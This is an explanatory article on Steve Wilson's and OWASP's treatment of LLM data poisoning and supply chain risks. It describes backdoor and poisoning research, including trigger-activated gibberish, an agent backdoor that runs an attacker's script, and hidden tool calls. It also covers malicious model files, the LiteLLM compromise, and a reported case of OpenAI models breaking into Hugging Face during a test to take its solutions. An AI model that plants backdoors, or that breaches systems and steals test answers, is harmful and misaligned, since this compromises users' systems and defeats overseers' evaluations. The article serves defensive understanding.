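# Steve Wilson on training data poisoning and LLM supply chain vulnerabilities

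## What does Steve Wilson mean by the LLM supply chain, and why does he think it is riskier than ordinary software's?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting which words come next. Most companies that build products on an LLM rent or download the model, then add software, data and plugins (extensions that connect the model to outside services) from other suppliers. Steve Wilson, a software executive and author, treats the model and these additions as a supply chain. He argues that it has all the weaknesses of an ordinary software supply chain and some new ones, because developers often cannot tell where a model or its training data came from, or what is in them.

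Wilson founded the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (the LLM Top 10), a ranked list of security risks. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit that publishes community-written security guidance. In September 2026, Wilson was a board member of OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which publishes the list, and chief AI and product officer at Exabeam (OWASP, 2026). He wrote *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security* (2024).

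Exabeam sells security software, as did Wilson's previous employer, Contrast Security. In August 2023, on The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson and Gavin Klondike -- OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release*, he said that Contrast tells customers it can help them with OWASP's older list, and that toolmakers had no such list to work from for AI. Security vendors also sponsor the GenAI project. Wilson and the project's sponsors therefore stand to gain when companies worry about these risks, which is a reason to want evidence from independent sources.

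### A list that began with ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023, Wilson was collecting papers and blog posts on LLM security and summarising them with ChatGPT. He then gave ChatGPT a few entries from OWASP's Top 10 for web applications and asked for a draft in the same format. According to *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the second chapter of the O'Reilly book, he sent the result to Jeff Williams, who was Contrast's chief technology officer and had written the first OWASP Top 10 in 2001. Wilson did not mention that ChatGPT had written most of the draft, and Williams encouraged him to go on.

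He expected 10 or 15 people to take an interest. By the time ReversingLabs, a vendor of supply chain security tools, reported on the project's first draft, 260 had signed up. Training data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) ranked last of the ten risks in that draft, and the supply chain had no entry. The group then spent a month brainstorming and wrote up 43 threats, which it cut to ten over several rounds of voting. In version 1.1 of the list, OWASP (2023) counts nearly 500 experts on the team, more than 125 of them active contributors. By then, poisoning had risen to third and supply chain vulnerabilities were fifth.

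A group wrote the OWASP entries, so Wilson's personal views have to come from his book, articles and interviews. Wilson signed version 1.1 as project lead, and Ads Dawson signed as lead for the vulnerability entries as a whole. OWASP credits the entries to sub-teams and names no separate leads for the ones on poisoning and the supply chain, though the poisoning entry links to Dawson's diagrams of two attacks on web datasets. Gavin Klondike, a security consultant, said on the podcast that he and a couple of other people wrote the top two entries, which cover other risks. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect, lists himself as founding co-lead in a speaker's biography.

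### What goes into a model, and who supplies it

Building a model starts with pre-training, in which developers gather an enormous amount of text and have the model repeatedly predict what comes next in it. After each round of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make the correct continuation more likely. Once training ends, the weights determine how the model behaves. A model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills a 16-gigabyte file.

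Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically example inputs paired with the outputs the developers want. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. An application can use embeddings of its company's documents to find the ones closest to a user's question, then paste the text of those documents into the prompt. This adds knowledge without changing the model's weights. The 2023 list counts tampering at any of the three stages as training data poisoning.

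How much of this a team takes from others depends on what it is building. *Safeguard your Gen AI journey with the OWASP Top 10* (Sotiropoulos and Wilson, 2023) describes a common path by which companies adopt generative AI, and each step adds new suppliers.

| What the team does | What it takes from others |
|---|---|
| Calls a hosted model over the internet | The model, and the operator's terms on what happens to the team's data |
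| Adds plugins | Third-party extensions and the services behind them |
| Brings its own documents | The tool that computes the embeddings, and the database that stores them |
| Hosts and fine-tunes a model | A pre-trained model, outside training data, a hosting provider |
| Automates longer chains of work | Frameworks such as LangChain, which connect models to other systems |

A company that runs an open model on its own machines often regains control of its confidential data, but Wilson pointed out on the podcast that it also takes on the "full supply chain problem". Renting a model leaves much of that problem to the operator, but the company then has to trust the operator's choices of data and training, usually without seeing them.

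### Log4Shell and the factory

Chapter 9 of Wilson's book, which appears in Japanese translation in O'Reilly's *弱点を発見する* (roughly "Finding the Weak Point"), covers the supply chain. On the morning of 10 December 2021, Wilson woke to an overnight message from David Lindner, his company's chief information security officer, asking for a call as soon as he was up. Over the previous 24 hours, attackers had been breaking into large companies around the world. The attacks were traced to one open-source library used in millions of applications.

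The library was Log4j, which Java programs use to write their logs, and the flaw became known as Log4Shell. Log4j treated certain strings in a log message as instructions to look something up at an outside address. An attacker could type such a string into a login box, for example, and make the server fetch and run code the attacker had chosen. Many of the exposed companies had never picked Log4j themselves. It had come inside another package, so they first had to find out whether they had it.

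Wilson studied business at university, not computer science, and the chapter uses the business definition of a supply chain, which is the whole process that leads from raw materials to the end user. A shortage of one semiconductor in China can halt production of the iPhone, and a substandard seat belt part from an outside supplier can force Ford to issue a recall under its own name. The seat belt is a much better comparison for security, because a missing chip is noticed right away, while a bad part stays in the car until somebody tests it or gets hurt.

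The chapter then turns to well-known failures of software supply chain security, for readers who know AI but are new to the subject. One of these, Log4Shell, was a vulnerability in code that companies did not know they were running. It involved no language model, so it supports only the part of Wilson's argument that concerns ordinary software.

### The new half of the argument

In *Securing AI with Steve Wilson*, O'Reilly's notes to a 2025 podcast, Wilson ranks the supply chain as the second most serious LLM risk, after prompt injection (text that tricks a model into doing something its developers did not intend). He calls the AI supply chain much more complicated than the traditional one. It still includes open-source libraries, but also gigabytes of weights and terabytes of training data, "and you don't know where they're coming from". A team that adopts Llama, Meta's downloadable model,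 as a component receives gigabytes of floating point numbers, and Wilson advises being somewhat sceptical about them.

He had explained the point about data more fully on The Application Security Podcast in 2023. Older predictive models, he said, often learned from carefully groomed and labelled datasets, and their makers knew where everything in them came from and what had been done to it. The makers of the first big language models collected text from across the internet. Wilson expected this to become more dangerous as more people learned of it, since anyone can put material on the web for the next model to learn from.

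Wilson tends to conflate the weights and the terabytes of training text, though they are problems for different people. Whoever pre-trains the model has to sort through the text. An application team mostly never sees it, because publishers of downloadable models commonly release the weights without it. The team inherits the effects of the data but can't check the data itself. That is arguably a worse position than the one Wilson describes, and the team can do little about pre-training data except choose its supplier carefully.

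Uploaded files are another risk. Hugging Face is a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download models and datasets, and Wilson likens it to GitHub, where programmers share source code. In *Supply chain threats highlight security gaps in LLMs and AI*, an article for TechRadar, he cites investigations that found up to one hundred potentially malicious models there. Those models were only potentially malicious, and the hub holds hundreds of thousands. The finding shows that nobody keeps bad files off the hub, but it gives little idea of how often a careful team would download one.

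The same article distinguishes label poisoning, which means giving data false labels to provoke a harmful response, from training data compromise, which means tainting part of the data to skew the model's judgments. Wilson adds that contamination can also happen by mistake, especially in datasets drawn from public internet sources.

The two deliberate kinds overlap, since a false label is itself tainted data. The distinction is clearest when applied to the stages of training. Pre-training uses raw text without human labels, so an attacker has to plant whole documents. Fine-tuning data pairs each input with a desired answer, so an attacker can falsify the answer and leave the input alone.

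Accidental contamination is the more useful addition because it can happen without an attacker. Wilson's example is LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Stanford researchers showed that it contained more than 3,000 images related to child sexual abuse. Developers then had to work out whether their models had been trained on it, and those who had kept no record of their training data had no way of knowing. Log4Shell had created the same problem for developers who didn't know whether their software contained the vulnerable library.

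Wilson's best-known phrase on the subject is "raging dumpster fire." In the TechRadar article, it refers to the software supply chain in general, of which AI is the latest part. According to Resilient Cyber's notes to an interview from before the book came out, he said much the same of the AI supply chain. Since he describes both this way, the phrase doesn't show which he thinks is worse.

### How much carries over from software

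LLM applications have almost all the dependency risks of ordinary software, because they still run on ordinary packages with ordinary bugs. Sotiropoulos and Wilson note that LangChain had already had vulnerabilities raised and fixed by August 2023. The OWASP group listed outdated and vulnerable third-party packages first among its examples of supply chain weakness. In *SoK*, a systematic study of vulnerabilities in the LLM supply chain, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) complain that research has concentrated on exotic problems, such as jailbreaks and hidden behaviours in models, and has overlooked flaws in the underlying software. A team that read Wilson only for what is new about AI could overlook them too.

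The practice of keeping an inventory of software components also applies to models. After an incident, a company needs to know which model it has, where it got the model and on what date. Wilson stressed the date on the podcast because if an intruder controlled a publisher's account for a week, only that week's downloads are suspect. But in 2023 the tools that scan software for known components did not recognise models, and he described nearly everything in the field as manual.

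A tainted model is harder to trace once someone fine-tunes it, because fine-tuning changes the weights and produces a new file with a new fingerprint. A search for the original won't find the new file, and only a record of which model it came from will connect the two.

Patching works less well for models than for ordinary software. Log4j's maintainers could fix the faulty code and publish a new version for everyone else to install. A poisoned model has no faulty line to correct, so its publisher has to retrain or withdraw it. A retrained model may answer differently on many questions unrelated to the fault, so every team that built on it has to test its product again. OWASP's 2023 advice to cover models in a patching policy is sound but limited, because patching a model usually means replacing it.

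Inspection carries over least from ordinary software to LLMs. A programmer can read source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers with no comments or function names. This difference has limits, because the feature behind Log4Shell had been in public code since 2013, and plenty of commercial software reaches its buyers in a form they cannot read. Readable code helps most once somebody suspects a flaw. An expert who is told where to look in Log4j can confirm the flaw within hours and say exactly which inputs trigger it.

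A team can mostly test a model's weights only from the outside, roughly as Ford tests a seat belt part by pulling on it until it breaks. This works well for faults that show up under ordinary use, but poorly for a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The model will pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

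## How can poisoned data, tampered models and plugins compromise an application?

Most of the documented harm has come from ordinary malicious code hidden in a software package or model file that a developer installed. Researchers know about poisoned training data almost entirely from experiments. OWASP's entries describe some demonstrations by security companies as actual attacks.

### Data that changes after somebody has checked it

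Many large image datasets are lists of links with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures from the linked sites. Someone who takes over one of those sites can replace the pictures, so later developers get different ones from those the dataset's makers saw. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* lists this as split-view poisoning. The term comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), in which Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues worked out what such an attack would cost.

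Anyone can take over a domain without hacking by buying it after it expires. For $60 a year, the researchers could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. To test whether so few images could affect a model, they swapped 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the data, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. Their attempts to make the model mislabel a chosen image succeeded 60% of the time.

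In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker changes online content just before it is copied for use as training data. For example, developers train on copies of Wikipedia, which the site makes twice a month by going through its articles in a predictable order. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before an article's turn stays in that copy.

These results are now partly out of date, because the prices are from 2023 and six of the ten datasets have since adopted checks that detect when an image has changed. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already tried split-view poisoning, and found none. This kind of poisoning was always less of a concern for language models, because their developers get most of their text from Common Crawl, which distributes copies of the pages it has collected.

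### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the percentage of training data an attacker controls hardly matters. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed some minimum percentage, and for a large model even 0.1% would be an enormous amount of text to plant. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

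They trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per weight (a token is a word or a piece of one), so larger models got more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

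The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed at all of them with 100. To measure success, the team added the trigger to 300 normal passages and calculated how much the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's continuations rose. A rise of 50 already meant visibly broken text, and by the end of training the rise was above 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

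The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in all. They made up 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard 12 billion. The poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model, but that model still learned the backdoor, possibly because larger models learn more from each example.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team trained the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the backdoor. In a separate test of another model, however, further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

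A model that writes gibberish on cue is a nuisance, and gibberish is much easier to teach than stealing data or writing insecure code. The team tested its main set of models straight after pre-training, before the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so it could not say whether the backdoor would survive into a product. A model with 13 billion weights is also small compared with the leading ones. Anthropic acknowledged these limits and added that an attacker's main difficulty is getting anything into the training set at all. It pointed out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer.

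### What later studies added

Earlier work on that difficulty looked at sources such as Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections instead.

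In a sample from Common Crawl, 3.4% of pages had comments. Graf and colleagues simulated planting their own, and 71.9% survived plain-text extraction. Of those, 5.5% passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Together, these figures give an attacker about a 0.13% chance of getting a comment into the data from a random page, so placing 250 would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. They consider that feasible with automated posting.

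This arithmetic favors the attacker because it counts a comment as equal to one of the 250 documents. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, a small fraction of the length of those documents. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it, and rewriting removed the gibberish kind of poison. But about two-thirds of planted false claims survived rewriting, so propaganda may be a more realistic use of this route than sabotage.

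Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a far more dangerous backdoor, one that would make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server when it encountered a trigger. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type during normal work. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model, with four billion weights, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. Without the trigger, it almost never did.

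That 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents, two thousand times as many as in the gibberish experiment. A rare string of symbols was a much less effective trigger, succeeding 10.5% of the time with the same amount of poison. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could teach a leading model to steal data, and Hu and colleagues' figures support that caution.

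It is also unclear how model size affects these attacks. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the backdoor worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival and found that larger models kept less of it after instruction training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. A fixed command and a general preference may behave differently, and both teams tested models far smaller than the leading ones.

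### Fine-tuning sets, user messages and retrieved documents

A team may download a whole fine-tuning dataset from a model hub. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant a hidden tool call (a request from the model to an outside program) in a model with four billion weights. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, however few clean examples the dataset contained, and success became common from about 1,000.

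A threshold of 1,000 is little protection against the dataset's publisher, who controls every example in it. The publisher still has to include plenty of clean examples, because otherwise the model misbehaves even without the trigger and a tester can notice.

Users can corrupt a system that learns from them. OWASP's poisoning entry cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Tay is a rare case of users corrupting a system in public, although the problem was partly that the bot would repeat whatever a user told it to, which isn't poisoning. Today's assistants generally don't change their weights during a conversation, but users could still poison the next version if a developer trains it on logged chats without checking them.

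An attacker can also mislead an application through the documents it looks up, without tampering with the model's training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, reports that an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each targeted question. The attacker needs a way to add documents to the collection, which is easy if the collection draws on public pages and harder if it holds only a company's own files. The owner can end the attack by deleting the malicious documents.

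### Edited models, adapters and lookalike accounts

An attacker who publishes a model can change its weights directly. In 2023 Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open model made by EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered other questions normally. Mithril used a technique called ROME, which finds the weights most responsible for a particular fact and changes them without retraining the model. It called the result PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from EleutherAI's. This was a demonstration that Mithril itself made public, though OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* calls it "an actual attack".

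Using a misspelt name is the part of the attack that anyone could copy. OWASP also describes someone publishing malware under the name of WizardLM, a popular model, after its makers had withdrawn the original. Model cards don't protect users from this kind of impersonation, because the impostor writes the card.

A LoRA adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves. A team might test the base model thoroughly and then load an adapter that invalidates the results. Some serving software can add adapters to a model while it is running. OWASP gives two hypothetical examples of malicious adapters.

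Hugging Face's conversion service was meant to make models safer by turning pickle files, which can run code, into safetensors files, which store only data. But the service had to load a file to convert it. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious model could take over the converter when it was loaded. An attacker could then have proposed changes to other people's models in the service's name. OWASP calls this an actual attack too, though HiddenLayer did it as research.

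### Malicious code in model files

An attacker can put malicious code in a model's pickle file without any special training of the model. Python runs the code as soon as it loads the file, before anyone has asked the model a question. This is an ordinary break-in that gives the attacker access to whatever the developer's computer can reach.

Wilson's figure of up to one hundred potentially malicious models matches the count of around 100 in JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. JFrog, which sells a product that blocks such models, says it counted only files with "real, harmful payloads". But later in the report, JFrog says that most of the "malicious" payloads are attempts by researchers or bug hunters to get code to run, and shows one that opens the calculator. It gives no number for the rest, so readers can't tell from the report how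 many of the hundred were criminal.

One model worried JFrog more. It opened a remote connection that would have given somebody control of the computer. The address belonged to a South Korean research network, which suggests that researchers may have been behind this one too. JFrog connected a decoy machine, but no commands arrived before the connection closed a day later. Users reported a related model as dangerous, and JFrog infers that they were victims. Hugging Face blocked the model.

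Newer counts are higher but no easier to interpret. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog figure of 400 models with malicious code out of more than a million, or at most 0.04%. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, which scans Hugging Face's library, had examined over four million models and found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700, or about 1.3%. The second rate is about thirty times the first, most likely because it includes suspicious files that are not necessarily harmful.

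Some uploads are clearly malicious. Rapid7 found an account whose model files installed remote access trojans, which let an attacker control the victim's computer remotely. In February 2025 ReversingLabs found two models with a similar purpose. According to CNCF's *nullifAI*, Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours, and the scanning tool was updated to detect threats in deliberately broken pickle files.

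In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face using a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the servers that process uploads. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the intruder was its own models, which broke in during an internal test of their hacking ability and took the test's solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

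### Packages and plugins

For several days at the end of December 2022, developers who installed the nightly (daily test) version of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, on Linux could get malware with it. PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton from its own package store. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public store for Python software, and the installer downloaded that one instead. The malware sent out files from developers' machines, including private keys for logging in to other systems. The uploader later said it had been research.

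The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 did more damage. LiteLLM is a library that connects applications to many models, so the machines that run it often hold valuable passwords and access keys. Attackers published two malicious versions that searched for these and sent them to an outside server. They probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, explained that one of the versions contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts. A developer who had installed that version could therefore trigger the attack without using LiteLLM.

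*LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites figures by Daniel Hnyk showing that the compromised versions of LiteLLM were downloaded 46,996 times in forty minutes. Many downloads from PyPI are automated, so this is not a count of victims. Hnyk also found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM would have accepted a bad version. Some teams could therefore have received the library without choosing it, like the companies affected by Log4Shell. LiteLLM's official ready-made installation was not affected because it specified exact versions of its components.

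The attack harmed Mercor, a company that hires experts to help train AI models, without requiring any tampering with a model. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* quotes the company as saying it was one of thousands of firms affected. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that a class action followed over a breach affecting more than 40,000 people.

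Plugins and tool connectors carry the same risk of bad code, and they add a risk from the data they exchange with the model. A connector receives whatever the model sends it, which may include private documents, and the model reads whatever the connector returns. A dishonest supplier can therefore copy the data, or return text containing instructions that the model may follow. The supplier can also wait until people trust the connector before misusing it. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a connector that let AI assistants send email, had worked properly through its early versions and then begun sending a hidden copy of every message to an outside address.

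## How did OWASP's categories change between 2023 and 2026?

Since version 1.0 in August 2023, every edition of the LLM Top 10 has listed poisoning and the supply chain as separate risks. OWASP has renamed both and swapped their order once.

| Edition | Poisoning | Supply chain | Plugins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 2023 | 10th: Training Data Poisoning | No entry | No entry |
| Versions 1.0 and 1.1, 2023 | 3rd: Training Data Poisoning | 5th: Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 7th: Insecure Plugin Design |
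| 2025 edition, published November 2024 | 4th: Data and Model Poisoning | 3rd: Supply Chain | No entry |
| 2026 edition, published August 2026 | 5th: Data and Model Poisoning | 4th: Supply Chain | No entry |

OWASP (2026) gives 3 August as the date of the latest edition. SC Media and ReversingLabs both list its categories in the order shown in the table. SC Media produced its summary in partnership with the OWASP project, and ReversingLabs interviewed Wilson. Cyber Security News instead ranks poisoning fourth and the supply chain fifth, which is probably a mistake.

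Training data poisoning rose from tenth to third in 2023 in large part because the group removed risks ranked above it. Six of the nine risks above it in the draft that ReversingLabs printed, including improper error handling and insufficient access controls, no longer had their own entries in the finished list.

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so the labels change meaning between editions. LLM03 was Training Data Poisoning in 2023 and Supply Chain in 2025. In 2026 it is Excessive Agency, which means letting a model do more than its task requires. If a security questionnaire doesn't give a year, LLM03 could refer to any of the three.

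### What "and Model" added

Respan (2026), which sells testing tools for AI agents, says OWASP renamed the entry once poisoning was no longer just a training-stage problem. That can't be the whole reason, because the 2023 entry already covered embeddings as well as pre-training and fine-tuning, and it also mentioned backdoors.

The old name, "Training Data Poisoning", also didn't fit PoisonGPT, a case OWASP cited under it that involved edited weights but no poisoned data. "Data and Model Poisoning" is a better title for a category that includes such a case.

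Most of the new text in the 2025 entry is about other things, though. OWASP added a warning about "malicious pickling" in models from shared repositories. It also warned that a backdoor can turn a model into a "sleeper agent", and cited a 2024 Anthropic paper on backdoors that persist through safety training.

The 2025 entry has five attack scenarios, and only the one about backdoors is new. That scenario mentions bypassed logins, stolen data and hidden commands, while the four older ones are mostly about biased, false or toxic answers. The addition brought the entry closer to the problems security teams usually deal with.

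OWASP still did not define model poisoning. The poisoning entry begins by defining data poisoning, and the explanation of weight editing is in the supply chain entry. Both the 2023 and 2025 versions also include the case of a user who unknowingly gives a model confidential information that later appears in its answers. That is a leak, and it is hard to see why OWASP counts it as poisoning.

### A longer supply chain entry, without plugins

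OWASP's 2023 supply chain entry listed five examples of weaknesses: outdated packages, vulnerable pre-trained models, poisoned crowd-sourced data, abandoned models, and unclear terms about what a model's operator may do with customers' data. The 2025 edition listed nine kinds of risk. The additions include LoRA adapters, model merging, models that run on phones and other devices, and licences.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a new one. It is popular on Hugging Face, where merged models had reached the top of a public leaderboard, and OWASP warned that attackers could use merging to get around reviews. A team may have checked each original model without testing the combination.

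A model on a phone is exposed because attackers can get a copy of the app. They take the app apart, replace its model with a tampered one and persuade people to install the altered version. OWASP cites one such attack that affected 116 apps on Google Play, including some for recognising cash or faces. Those apps used older predictive models, so the attack shows that the method works on apps but not how often anyone uses it against language models.

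A dataset's licence may forbid commercial use, and a company that ignores it can face legal trouble without any attacker being involved. The 2025 entry also has scenarios about firmware flaws in rented servers and data left in the memory of graphics chips. This breadth is useful in a checklist for choosing suppliers, but it makes the category's rank harder to interpret, because a licence breach and a backdoored adapter have little in common besides involving something from outside the company.

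OWASP also dropped plugins in the same revision. In 2023, the supply chain entry included advice to use only reputable plugins and a scenario in which a flight-search plugin generated fake links to scam users. A separate entry, Insecure Plugin Design, covered plugins that accepted unsafe input or had weak access controls. According to Respan, OWASP divided this material between Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool may do, and Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from.

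The second half of that division is hard to find because the 2025 supply chain entry never mentions plugins. Readers worried about a dishonest plugin supplier therefore had less guidance than in 2023. Plugins may have returned in the 2026 entry. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* includes them in its one-line description of that entry, but SC Media's summary mentions only models, training data, adapters and model artifacts.

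### What the 2026 entries add

Wilson led the 2026 edition with Rock Lambros. OWASP added no new categories because it thought thin ones would fragment the list. Instead, it added new problems to the existing entries.

The supply chain entry gained what Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls "artifact-trust failure". A model artifact is the file or files that make up a model, and the failure occurs when a team relies on one that isn't what it is supposed to be. For example, someone might swap the file after the team has tested it. The 2025 entry had already warned that model cards don't guarantee where a model came from, so the 2026 entry extends that concern to swapped files.

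The poisoning entry gained fine-tuning subversion, in which an attacker uses the tuning process to remove a model's safety behaviour or install triggers. The attack was already in the 2025 edition, but in the supply chain entry. In that edition's example, an attacker fine-tunes a popular model to remove its safety features, makes sure it still scores well on safety benchmarks, and uploads it to Hugging Face for others to use.

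Respan says the 2026 poisoning entry also covers retrieval (looking up documents to add to a prompt) and the distribution of models. Distribution is part of the supply chain, so the poisoning and supply chain categories now overlap more than in 2025.

### Weighing the vote against incidents

In 2023 Wilson expected later editions to draw on data from real breaches, as other OWASP lists did. In 2026 he told ReversingLabs that the risks had been purely theoretical when the list began, and that there was now, for the first time, enough data "to really weigh into the decision making".

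The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that read each record and sort it by type. Of these records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort. The incidents counted for a quarter of the final ranking and the practitioners' vote for three quarters. The project leaders gave the vote more weight so that one noisy year of data could not overturn the judgement of hundreds of people.

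OWASP probably combined scores of some kind rather than averaging the two sets of ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, so its weighted average rank would be 3.5 at best (three quarters of 1 plus a quarter of 11). A risk that came third in both would rank above that, yet prompt injection still finished first. Readers can't work out from the final list how a risk ranked in the vote or on incidents.

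That matters here because the published accounts focus on other risks. Invicti, Respan and ReversingLabs all report that misinformation ranked much higher in the incident data than in the vote, and prompt injection much lower. None gives the incident rank of poisoning or the supply chain.

Both risks fell one place because Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third. Without it, the first four entries would be the same in 2025 and 2026, in the same order, so the fall is not evidence that either risk became less serious.

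### What a rank can't show

In its 2026 document, OWASP says the count of prompt injections is low because teams fight the problem hard, which means "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). This may well be true, but the count can't confirm it, because it would also be low if the attacks were rare.

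Poisoning could also have a low count because vulnerability databases contain only flaws that somebody has found and reported. Stolen passwords or a crashing computer give people a reason to look for a malicious package like the bad versions of LiteLLM, but the owner of a backdoored model may never come across the trigger. The incident data would look much the same whether poisoning is rare or common but unnoticed. The vote doesn't solve this problem, since the voters haven't seen the unnoticed attacks either.

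A high rank shows that many practitioners think a risk deserves attention, which is useful to a team that has no plan yet. But it doesn't measure how likely the risk is or how much damage it could do, and it doesn't reflect what the team is building. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' messages should worry about poisoning far more than one that only sends requests to a hosted model, wherever poisoning ranks on the list.

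### One risk or two?

In the 2025 edition, OWASP acknowledged that some risks in the supply chain entry also appear under poisoning, and said the entry focuses on their supply chain aspects.

There is a good case for keeping supply chain and poisoning as separate categories. The first covers how a fault gets in, the second covers what someone did to the data or the model, and either can happen without the other. The LiteLLM attack came through a supplier and involved no poisoning. Tay's users corrupted the chatbot without going through a supplier, and an employee could poison a company's own fine-tuning data. The work also often falls to different people, because an engineer who tracks software packages may know little about training data.

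The distinction is much less useful for a team that doesn't train models itself, because nearly all the poisoning it has to worry about comes from a supplier. If the team downloads a model with a backdoor, both categories cover it, and the remedy is to replace the model. Wilson's own account of the supply chain includes training data and weights, so he doesn't separate the two categories either.

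The split may also affect the ranking. Someone who worries mainly about malicious models on Hugging Face has two entries to choose from in the vote, and might have ranked a single combined entry higher than either. OWASP faces the same choice when it sorts incidents, since a malicious model file fits both descriptions, so the count for each category depends partly on the rule for choosing between them.

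On balance, the distinction between poisoning and supply chain vulnerabilities is worth keeping, but OWASP doesn't apply it consistently. Malicious pickling is ordinary malware that can leave the model's answers unchanged, so it belongs under the supply chain. Editing a model's weights changes the model itself, so it belongs under poisoning. But the 2025 edition discusses pickling under poisoning and weight editing under the supply chain.

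Planted documents are even harder to classify. If an attacker adds misleading files to the collection that an application searches, the attack could fall under at least two categories in the 2026 edition, poisoning or Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which covers attacks on the search itself. If the files contain instructions to the model, prompt injection applies too. A team recording an incident would do better to note separately how the fault got in and what it did before assigning an OWASP number.

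### The separate list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. It covers agents, which are systems in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks with some independence. According to Invicti, the LLM Top 10 applies when the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model can act, using tools and memory and affecting other systems. Many incidents don't fit clearly under one list, and OWASP advises people to read both.

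The agentic list has its own supply chain entry, ASI04, which covers the tools, connectors and other agents that an agent relies on. Developers normally choose software packages before they release a product, so they can check them first, but an agent may find and load a new tool while it is running, when nobody is there to check it. The postmark-mcp connector, which became malicious only after several harmless versions, fits ASI04 better than any entry in the 2025 LLM list.

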